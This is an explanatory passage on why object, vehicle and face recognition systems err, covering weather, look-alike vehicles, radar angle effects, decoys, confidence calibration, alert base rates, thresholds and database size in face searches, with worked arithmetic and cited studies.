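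Small objects were the hardest to detect. Under a stricter overlap rule, no detector reached 10% on objects seen from the air that covered fewer than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. The pickup truck in the first section, at about 1,000 pixels, would fall into this group. People who appeared large in the image were the easiest to detect, and every detector scored at least 58% on them without further training.

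Further training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial images from 18.7% to 27.1% but lowered scores on images taken from the ground.

Some of the errors came from the scoring method. People had included the gun barrel when they drew boxes around tanks, but the detectors often left it out, so a box around the right vehicle could still fail the overlap test. The study provides little evidence about the effect of weather. Its results are not split by weather, and all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effect of Nordic snow can't be separated from that of viewpoint or location. The study does show how far performance can drop on military scenes. In a separate Dutch study from 2026, which the section on remedies covers, accuracy ranged from 45% to 88% across just three videos from Ukraine.

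### Reports from systems in use

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for a military system come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven. It said that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that the software's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions. Maven has also reportedly confused a truck with a tree or a ravine.

Later accounts disagree about whether snow, desert or poor visibility caused the drop below 30%. If snow or desert caused it, the training images may have lacked such backgrounds, and adding them could help. Poor visibility would have kept some of the information from reaching the sensor, and more training images could not restore it.

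The Maven percentages are also hard to compare with the benchmark scores above because "correct" could mean precision, recall or the share of all answers that were right, and each depends on the mix of objects and the threshold. The figures describe the 2024 software, and the growth in Maven's use since then is not a measure of its accuracy. The Somalia error rate in Katrina Manson's 2026 book is even older.

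A Ukrainian developer estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of camouflaged targets. This is one practitioner's judgement, not a test result, and it concerns missed targets rather than misidentified ones. Still, it shows the need to account for opponents who deliberately make targets harder to see, which a benchmark of buses in the rain does not do.

Civilian driving offers evidence from much larger fleets. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The software relies mainly on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four reported crashes in reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

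The case began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a process that can lead to a recall, so opening it did not mean that a defect had been found. Nor can an error rate be calculated from the four crashes without knowing how many kilometres the cars had driven in similar conditions without crashing. But the investigation raises the question of whether a system detects when its view has become too poor to rely on, which most benchmarks do not test.

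### What simulated weather cannot show

Researchers simulate bad weather partly because collections of real images are small. People have to label those images by hand, which *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) calls prohibitively labour-intensive. Simulation also lets researchers change only the fog while keeping the same truck in the same place, which is rarely possible in real weather.

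An artificial layer of fog or streaks may make a test too easy, because real weather changes much more than the air between the camera and the truck. Rain makes roads shiny, and drivers switch on their headlights. Snow settles on the truck itself, and the camera adjusts its exposure. The artificial layer usually includes none of these effects.

A simulation can also make a test too hard. The CLIP study used single pictures with fixed grey dots, but real snowflakes move, so a system that combines several video frames can recover parts of the vehicle that are hidden in one frame. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists object appearance, sensor characteristics, background and scene composition among the differences between artificial and real images.

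*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compared detectors trained on images with artificial fog with one trained on clear images, testing them all in real fog. The detector trained on clear images did slightly better than the others. The researchers suggest that errors in estimating distance, which determines how much fog to add to each pixel, may have left patterns that do not occur in real fog.

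*FogDrive*, the simulated driving dataset mentioned earlier, advises checking any result obtained with it against real measurements before applying it to real fog. The same advice applies to simulated rain on a tank, where real measurements are much harder to get.

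## Why does a recognition system confuse objects that look alike?

Even on a clear day, a recognition system can mistake a harmless object for a target. A classifier compares numbers calculated from images, and two different objects can produce almost the same numbers.

### Neighbours in feature space

The layers of a neural network turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred or more. These numbers act as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in a feature space. During training, the network adjusts its calculations until images with the same label land close together and away from images with other labels. The last step divides the space into regions, one for each class, and assigns a new image the class of the region it lands in.

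Suppose a network uses only two features, each scored between 0 and 1. One measures how box-like the outline is, and the other measures how strongly a pattern of wheels or tracks stands out along the bottom. Tanks typically score near (0.8, 0.9) and trucks near (0.9, 0.2). A tracked farm tractor scores (0.7, 0.7), which is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, from the tanks and √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54, from the trucks. If the network picks the nearest class, it classifies the tractor as a tank.

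A feature that responds to turrets would distinguish a tank from a tracked tractor, but training produces such a feature only if the training images can't be told apart without it. If those images include no tractors, tracks alone may be enough to identify the tanks.

Features in real networks rarely have such plain meanings, and they describe the surroundings as well as the object. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLIP-type model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The distances between the pictures' features largely reflected which video they came from, so a howitzer and a lorry on the same snowy road may be closer than two howitzers in different videos. Pictures of the same class of vehicle were not consistently close together, although photographs of the same dog breed were. The paper suggests this is because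 military vehicles are rarer in the model's training data and appear against less varied backgrounds. Three videos are too few to separate the effect of background from that of image quality.

Face recognition, which a later section covers, also relies on distances between such points.

### What distance removes first

Take a camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 10-degree field of view. At a distance d, its picture covers a width of 2d·tan(5°), which is 350 metres at 2 kilometres. A vehicle seven metres long then covers about 38 pixels. At 4 kilometres, it covers 19. For a vehicle that is also 2.5 metres high and has road wheels 80 centimetres apart, the numbers are:

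| Distance | Width of one pixel | Vehicle length | Vehicle height | Spacing of wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 18 cm | 38 pixels | 14 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| 4 km | 36 cm | 19 pixels | 7 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| 8 km | 73 cm | 10 pixels | 3 pixels | 1.1 pixels |

The Soviet-designed T-62 and T-72 tanks are about the same size, but the T-62 has five road wheels on each side and the T-72 has six. To record a repeating pattern such as a row of wheels correctly, a camera needs at least two pixels per repeat. At 4 kilometres the wheels are already close to that limit, even without blur from haze or vibration. At 8 kilometres nobody can count them, though the vehicle is still visible as an oblong. The difference in wheel count therefore disappears at a much shorter range than the outline the tanks share.

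A rule of thumb for human observers gives similar distances. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, reported how many pairs of dark and light lines had to fit across an object's smallest dimension for observers to succeed half the time. They needed about one pair to notice the object, four to tell what kind of vehicle it was and just over six to name the model. At two pixels per pair, that is 2, 8 and 13 pixels. The vehicle in the table is 14 pixels high at 2 kilometres, just above the threshold for naming the model. At 4 kilometres it is below the threshold for telling what kind of vehicle it is, but even at 8 kilometres it is above the threshold for being noticed. Software may do better or worse than these observers with the same pixels.

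Distance also obscures a vehicle's true size. A 7-metre vehicle at 2 kilometres and a 14-metre one at 4 kilometres both cover 38 pixels. In *Vehicle Re-identification in Aerial Imagery* (2019), most vehicle-type errors were confusions between hatchbacks and SUVs. The paper attributes this to their similar appearance from above and the difficulty of estimating their actual size. A system can calculate a vehicle's size if it has the distance to it, but a classifier given only a cut-out resized to a standard format cannot.

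### An answer for every object

A closed-set classifier has to choose one of the classes in its training, even for an object that belongs to none of them. Many classifiers first give each class a raw score z and then convert the scores to shares with a formula called softmax:

share of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and car, and an image gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67% for tank, 24% for truck and 9% for car. If the image with these scores actually shows a tractor, the percentages are the same, because the formula divides the full 100% among the three listed classes.

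The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 also produce 67%, 24% and 9%, even though scores this low could mean that the object matches all three classes badly.

Many detectors avoid this problem by converting each class's raw score separately, with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of −8 then becomes 0.0003, and the detector reports nothing. But a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88, so this method helps only if tractors get low raw scores. Training does little to lower those scores unless the training images include tractors not marked as targets.

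Some systems can answer "unknown". *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) publishes a confusion table for one of them, which compares the true type of each vehicle with the system's answer. These are the counts for five types of civilian vehicle:

| True type | Car | SUV | Pickup | Minivan | Large van | Bus | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
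| Car | 1,284 | 45 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| SUV | 26 | 1,916 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Pickup | 2 | 12 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Minivan | 1 | 3 | 0 | 115 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Large van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 3,795 vehicles in the table, the system gave 113 a wrong name and labeled 118 "unknown". In 71 of the 113 wrong names, it mistook a car for an SUV or an SUV for a car. It never mistook a car or an SUV for a large van or a bus. All the vehicles were of types the system knew, so the table does not show how often it would answer "unknown" for an unfamiliar type, such as a tractor.

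### Outline or surface pattern

A recognition system can mistake a tractor for a tank because they share part of their outline, or a van in camouflage paint for a tank because they share a surface pattern. Researchers disagree about whether networks rely mainly on shape or on texture, so it is unclear which resemblance causes more errors.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the measure that most later studies use:

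shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

N(shape) is the number of images the model classifies by shape, and N(texture) is the number it classifies by texture. In the original test, people classified images by shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so about 22% of the time.

Later work has weakened this finding. In a study for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people often disagreed about what the textures in the test images were. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because the textures were hard to recognise.

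*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores. The scores rose as much as they did with training meant to reduce reliance on texture, although neither the networks nor the shapes had changed. The shape-bias formula also ignores images that a model classifies by neither shape nor texture. A model that gets three images right by shape, one by texture and 96 wrong has a shape bias of 75%.

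*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the 2019 conclusion, using tests that suppress features instead of setting them against each other. Other researchers accept that networks should use shape more and have tried to make them do so, either by changing the training (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet*) or by changing the network itself (*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, 2026).

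Relying more on shape would probably help with the camouflage-painted van, but it would do little for the tractor or the two tanks, because their shapes are similar.

### Tanks, howitzers and a bulldozer

Most published figures on how often recognition systems confuse military vehicles come from radar. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained networks entirely on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones from the MSTAR benchmark. The networks were 87.9% accurate overall, but they recognised the D7 bulldozer 99% of the time and the T-72 tank only 76.1% of the time. They labelled 20.4% of the T-72 images as T-62s, about 85% of their errors on that tank.

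Other confusions are harder to explain. The network in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition MultiCategory SAR Image Classification* (2024) was right 97.75% of the time on the same benchmark, yet it mistook some T-72 tanks for bulldozers and labelled 5.32% of ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft guns as BTR-70 troop carriers. The paper suggests that similar rectangular outlines caused the first error and round turrets the second, but these are guesses based on how the vehicles look to people. The network recognised every bulldozer correctly, so in a weapon the first error would mean missed tanks but no attacks on bulldozers.

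Which vehicles look alike also depends on the method. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) compiled results for several older recognition methods after a change in the radar's downward angle. Each row shows how one method labelled images of the T-72:

| Method | T-72 (correct) | 2S1 howitzer | BRDM-2 scout car | ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation filter (EMACH) | 66% | 7% | 9% | 18% |
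| Support vector machine | 73% | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| Conditional Gaussian model | 72% | 16% | 5% | 7% |
| AdaBoost | 75% | 11% | 9% | 5% |

The correlation filter most often mistook the tank for an anti-aircraft gun, while the other three most often mistook it for a howitzer. A list of look-alikes made for one system may therefore leave out the objects that another system confuses most often.

On ordinary photographs, accuracy depends heavily on the model. The 18 vehicle types in the study by van Woerden and colleagues include the T-62, the T-72 and the newer T-90. Without further training, an early CLIP model correctly identified the vehicle in 31.0% of the clear photographs, and the largest newer model did so in 88.5%. Software can therefore tell similar vehicles apart when a photograph is sharp and the vehicle fills the frame. Van Woerden and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining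 errors were between the three tanks.

When a recognition system is wrong, the correct answer is often its second choice. In *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026), a network confused compact pickups with cars built on the same platform. It also confused semi-trailers with trucks, because pictures of the trailers usually included the towing truck. Its score for vehicle type rose from 96.1% to 99.2% when the researchers also accepted a correct second choice. A short list of candidates helps a police officer searching for a car, but not a weapon that attacks based on its first answer.

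### When the vehicle turns

A vehicle's radar image can change more when the vehicle turns than when a different vehicle takes its place. MSTAR's radar used a wavelength λ of about 3 centimetres and could distinguish points 30 centimetres apart. To distinguish points a distance δ apart, a radar has to view the vehicle over an arc of λ/(2δ) radians, which for MSTAR is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

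A flat side of length L sends a strong echo straight back only if it faces the radar to within about λ/(2L) radians, where λ is the radar's wavelength. For a side five metres long, that is roughly 0.2 degrees. If the side faces the radar this closely at some point within the 3-degree arc, it appears in the image as a bright line. If the vehicle turns another five degrees, the line disappears and other parts dominate, such as corners that return echoes over a wider range of angles.

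*Enlightening Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge of Confounding Factors* (2016) describes the effect of such a turn on appearance as drastic. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in angle can alter which parts give the strongest echoes, so images of one type vary more and different types become harder to separate. A turned turret, an open door or a missing fuel tank adds more variation. Camus and colleagues simulated each vehicle at every half-degree of rotation to cover the changes with angle.

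Shaya's experiment with ten vehicle types that lacked training images from the test angle, described earlier for a 45-degree gap, also covered smaller gaps:

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Correct if no type has images from the test angle | Correct if the other 30 types have them | Labelled as one of those 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
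| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

With a gap of 15 degrees, most images still resembled the same vehicle from the familiar angle. Even with a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly identified the 30 well-covered types 68.6% of the time, so a user checking only those would see little evidence of the problem. Each row comes from a single pair of angles, so the percentages could differ for other pairs.

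A vehicle's surroundings can change its radar image even when the viewing angle stays the same. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same SUV in three places. Shadows from objects in a factory area can hide part of its echo, while nearby trees can add echoes. Liu, Li and colleagues also note that aircraft are harder to classify by radar than vehicles or ships, because their smooth, streamlined surfaces produce less distinctive echoes.

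### How the list of classes builds in errors

When Camus and colleagues counted the T-62 and the T-72 as one class, "main battle tanks", accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.1% without any change in the networks. Merging classes can never lower accuracy, because it only turns some wrong answers into right ones. An army that would treat the two tanks alike loses little by not telling them apart.

Putting tanks and civilian lorries in one class raises the score in the same way but removes the distinction that matters most. A detector with a single "vehicle" class, as in the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, can be right every time and still give no reason to attack one vehicle rather than another. If a later stage treats every "vehicle" in an area as hostile, that rule causes the error, and a more accurate detector would not correct it.

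A list with only military classes has the opposite fault. All 18 types in van Woerden and colleagues' test are military, including "military truck", so a classifier with that list can only give a civilian lorry a military name. This is easier to fix in CLIP than in most models, because a user can add "civilian lorry" as another text without retraining. The fix still requires someone to think of adding that class, and the two kinds of lorry have to look different.

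Even a detailed list of civilian vehicle types may not help with targeting. Liu and colleagues sort their 40 vehicle types by purpose, structure, size and mass, and place pickups under trucks because they can carry both people and cargo. That is reasonable for a study of radar echoes, but it doesn't distinguish a pickup carrying produce from one carrying rockets.

The same applies to people, because the large public image collections used to train many detectors have just one "person" class, which includes soldiers, farmers and medics. Under the law of war, whether someone may be attacked depends on their role and on what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected but still wears the same uniform. Adding an "armed person" class would not solve this, since civilians in many places carry rifles, and software can mistake other objects for guns, as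 a later section describes.

### Decoys and camouflage

Armies exploit these weaknesses deliberately. A decoy is a harmless object that resembles a real target in the features the model measures. Camouflage makes a real target's features more like those of the background or a civilian object. The recognition model may be working exactly as it did in testing when it makes either mistake.

Decoys fooled people long before neural networks existed, and they still do. In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian replicas of US-made rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, a figure that came from the Ukrainian side. In that account, operators watched the replicas through drone cameras, so the episode is evidence about what an image can show, not about any particular software. A better classifier would have helped only if the images contained a difference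 between the replicas and the real launchers.

According to Zhou and colleagues, early studies of radar recognition systems reported detection rates separately for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets. A combined accuracy figure depends on what share of the test vehicles were camouflaged, and an opponent can camouflage a different share of its own vehicles at any time.

A decoy that looks real on camera may still give off the wrong heat or return the wrong radar echo, so a second kind of sensor can expose it. The same check could show that farm machinery is not the launcher it happens to resemble. But decoy makers can study the sensors they expect and improve their copies, while a farmer does not know which features of his machine resemble a weapon.

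## Why does a system report high confidence when it is wrong?

Nothing in a network's arithmetic makes its confidence score equal the probability that its answer is right, even though the score looks like a probability. A common training method penalises the network by −ln(s) for each image, where s is its score for the correct class. The penalty falls from 0.105 at a score of 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99, so training keeps pushing scores upwards even after the network names every training image correctly. The penalty covers only the training images, so it does not make the scores match the network's accuracy on other images.

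### Checking scores against results

In a perfectly calibrated model, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

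Suppose a detector reports 100 trucks. Sixty reports have an average confidence score of 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are correct, a gap of 0.2. The other 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 20 of them (50%) are correct, a gap of 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the reports, which is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

A low ECE can hide errors on look-alikes. If a classifier labels 100 objects as tanks, each with a score of 0.9, and ten of them are tractors, its ECE is zero because it is right 90% of the time, even though it is wrong about every tractor. ECE also leaves out objects that a detector never reported. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, especially in small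 tests.

### When the images change

Engineers can correct a model's confidence after training, commonly with temperature scaling, in which they divide the raw scores by a constant T before applying softmax. In the previous section, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave "tank" a confidence of 67%. With T = 2, that drops to 51%. Engineers choose T so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a set of labelled images. If those images are all clear and fog later lowers accuracy but not the raw scores, the corrected confidence will be too high.

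A system's raw confidence scores can stay high on unfamiliar images because they mostly reflect how far an image is from the boundaries between classes in feature space. An image can be far from those boundaries and also far from every training image.

Calibration can fail when the share of tanks changes, even if every vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose half the objects in the calibration set are tanks, and "tank" reports with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. At that score, tanks outnumber other objects by 9 to 1. If only one object in 100 is a tank where the system is used, the ratio becomes 9 to 99, and the same score is right about 8% of the time.

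Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and tested them after realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different share of sick patients. Models with large-scale pre-training stayed better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration images also improved calibration after a change, but on several tasks it made calibration worse on familiar images.

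For detectors, Mahin and colleagues measured ECE in the same road tests that showed large losses of accuracy at night:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The confidence scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in every other condition. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether scores are too high or too low, but fewer than one in five of DETR's car detections at night were correct, so most of its calibration error at night is probably overconfidence.

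YOLO11m's expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly at night, although its mean average precision (mAP) fell by more than half. This is possibly because such detectors can output many boxes with confidence scores near zero, almost all of them wrong. Those boxes count as well calibrated and can outweigh the few with high scores.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A vision-language model can give two kinds of confidence score. A user can ask the model for a number, or software can read the probability the model assigned to each piece of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on 100 food photographs, with four possible answers for each.

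In simulated severe darkness, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as guessing. Its average written confidence fell by only three percentage points, to 87%, and its internal probability fell by six. In milder conditions, the internal probability was usually much better than the written confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Recalibrating the model on clear photographs made its overconfidence in severe darkness worse. On clear photographs, its written confidence was about 90% but its answers were right 99% of the time, so temperature scaling raised its confidence scores. In severe darkness, the scores were already far too high, and raising them increased the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.65 to 0.76.

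A follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), reports 60% accuracy instead of 22% for the same model at the same level of darkness, so it is uncertain how far accuracy falls.

Researchers have also tried to train models to report their confidence more accurately. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has models give one score for what is in the image and another for their reasoning. In a review of 1,000 answers, high-confidence errors came mainly from visual details that were misread or absent from the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the text that an eight-billion-parameter model produced before it gave its confidence. The model's confidence about the image barely changed in roughly 64 to 73% of cases before confidence training and 70 to 79% after it. Training can therefore improve the scores on average without tying them more closely to the model's account of the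 image.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that engineers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well. They then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

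Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He still thought the Air Force should keep pursuing AI for detecting targets.

The test involved a change of viewpoint, and Simpson did not mention weather. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show how much each contributed. Shaya's radar experiments showed that a change of angle alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Shaya calls the resulting misidentifications confident but reports no confidence scores, so his results support only the claim that accuracy fell. Defense One's report does not explain how the 25% and 90% figures were calculated.

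Some retellings of the test have changed the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* called the surface-to-surface missile a surface-to-air one. Military Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which Simpson did not say. The test shows how an experimental program failed in 2021 and gives no error rate for current systems.

The failure comes from a shortage of training images, which is harder to fix for weapons than for self-driving cars. According to Defense One, car developers can photograph pedestrians from many angles, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get.

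*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident, wrong outputs in another. The evidence shows that this can happen, but not that it always does. In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), for example, several newer methods for mapping the ground from combined optical and radar images had confidence levels that matched their accuracy fairly closely, and the best one did so even under cloud. Engineers need labelled images from the new environment to find out how a particular system behaves there.

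### Why most alerts can be false

In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. It detects 90% of the military vehicles (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly reports 5% of the civilian ones as military (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 9 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, so about 15% of its alerts are correct. If snow lowers the sensitivity to 60% and raises the false-positive rate to 10%, the detector flags 6 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, and about 6% of its alerts are correct.

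The higher false-positive rate alone would reduce the share of correct alerts to about 8%, compared with about 11% for the loss of sensitivity alone. For half the alerts to be correct in clear weather, the detector could wrongly report only 9 of the 990 civilian vehicles, or 0.9%.

All this can happen even when a detector's scores are perfectly calibrated for this mix of vehicles. The alerts in clear weather would then have an average score of about 0.15, which means that most of them are false, but a user who sees only a box on the screen doesn't see those scores.

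In tests by Mahin and colleagues, 43% of Faster R-CNN's truck reports were correct in clear weather, but only 7% were correct at night. The detector also found a smaller share of the trucks at night, 41% instead of 56%. Yet the published rates imply that its false truck reports fell from about 0.46 per image to 0.24. The share of correct reports fell because there were about one-fourteenth as many trucks per image at night. Even with the clear-weather error rates, having so few trucks would have reduced the share of correct reports to about 5%.

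### What a higher threshold buys

For the same 1,000 vehicles in clear weather, again with invented rates, three threshold settings might give these results:

| Threshold | Military vehicles reported (of 10) | Civilian vehicles reported (of 990) | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Medium | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| High | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes 49 false alerts but also loses five of the nine military vehicles found at the low setting. An analyst looking for places to examine more closely might accept the low setting. If a weapon attacked everything it reported, one attack in five would hit a civilian vehicle even at the high setting.

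Taylor and colleagues give a formula for choosing the threshold. Let λ be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object, and let p be the probability that a report is correct. Reporting the object produces 1 − p false alarms on average. Leaving it out misses p objects on average, which is as bad for the user as λp false alarms. Reporting is therefore the better choice if p is at least 1/(1 + λ).

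A driver-assistance system might accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss, so its threshold is about 9%. If a commander considers an attack on a civilian vehicle 99 times as bad as a missed launcher, λ is 1/99 and the threshold is 99%.

The formula works only if p is calibrated. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on ordinary driving images, the corrected probabilities had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points. In fog, however, 17% of the boxes with a probability near 9% were real objects. These probabilities were too low, so the system would discard some boxes it should have kept. A later section covers remedies, including separate thresholds for different weather conditions.

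Very high thresholds are also hard to check. Even 300 correct reports in a row would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, and only in conditions like those in the test.

Raising the confidence threshold does not help if wrong answers score as high as right ones. If every answer scores about 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 keeps all the errors, and a threshold of 0.95 rejects every answer, including the correct ones.

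In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous tested whether a threshold set on clear photographs still worked on degraded ones. He compared two models compressed to use less memory, setting each model's threshold so that it answered 90% of the clear photographs. In severe simulated glare, the two-billion-parameter model still answered 65% of the photographs and was wrong on 12% of the full set. The seven-billion-parameter model answered only 44% and made no errors. However, the test had only 100 photographs, and 44 correct answers out of 44 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% on the photographs the model answers.

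## When does face recognition pick out the wrong person?

Face recognition systems also compare a score with a threshold, but their score measures how similar two faces are. Recent software rarely confuses two strangers in good photographs. Poor photographs and very large databases make errors more likely, and even the best software confuses identical twins.

### From a face to a score

The software first finds the face in a photograph, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network turns the result into a list of numbers, or vector, which marks a point in a feature space like the one described for vehicles. Points from photographs of the same person should be close together.

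A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To calculate a · b, the software multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the products. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

Suppose a network uses only two features and turns a new photograph of a woman into (0.6, 0.8). Her passport photograph is (0.8, 0.6), a stranger's is (1, 0) and her sister's is (0.28, 0.96). All these vectors have a length of 1, so the similarity is just a · b. It is 0.96 for her passport photograph, 0.60 for the stranger's and 0.94 for her sister's. With a threshold of 0.9, the software matches the woman to both herself and her sister. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude the sister, but a slightly worse photograph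 of the woman might then fail to match her passport.

Face recognition algorithms score similarity on different scales. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, Grother (2026) compares scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave the pair 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score as high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same photographs, and one of them gave a score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach.

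The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that score below it. The system's owner chooses the balance between these errors by setting the threshold.

### Why the size of the database matters

A passport gate checks one claimed identity. It compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, so each traveller gives it one chance of a false match. A search for an unknown person compares the face with every photograph in a database, and each comparison is another chance to be wrong. If the person is not in the database, the average number of false matches is the number of photographs multiplied by the false match rate. At one false match per million comparisons, the results are:

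| Photographs searched | False matches per search, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 200 million | 200 | almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that the database holds one photograph per person, that the software compares the face with every photograph, and that the threshold stays the same as the database grows. It also assumes that any two strangers are equally likely to match, although the likelihood depends on their age, sex and origin. The last column also assumes that the comparisons are independent.

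In practice, the owner of a large database would set a stricter threshold. To limit false matches to one in every 1,000 searches of 200 million photographs, the false match rate would have to be one in 200 billion comparisons. A threshold that strict would also reject some correct matches. In tests by NIST (2019), at least 5% of images produced scores too low for software to tell true matches from false ones, even though the right person often ranked first. Algorithms have improved since then, but a stricter threshold still rejects more correct matches.

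Other systems have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces. If the right person is not in the database, all eight are wrong, so Grother puts the false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. The list can still help an investigator who treats it as a set of leads, but the top candidate is only the person in the database whose face the software rated most similar.

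### Portraits, street photographs and drone images

According to Grother, a face recognition search will succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the database contains a recent enough photograph of the person, and the image is unmanipulated and has few quality problems. He adds caveats for cases such as twins and covered faces.

He put his own portrait from 2004 into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of himself. Current algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in shadow, in full profile or with his head tilted by 55 degrees. The test used one man who was certain to be in the database, so it shows what the software can do but gives no error rate.

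Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition is expected to work. They include limits on lighting, blur, resolution, facial expression and how far the head may turn. In the strict version he illustrates, the head turns sideways or tilts up or down by no more than 5 degrees. People can meet these limits when they cooperate with a photographer.

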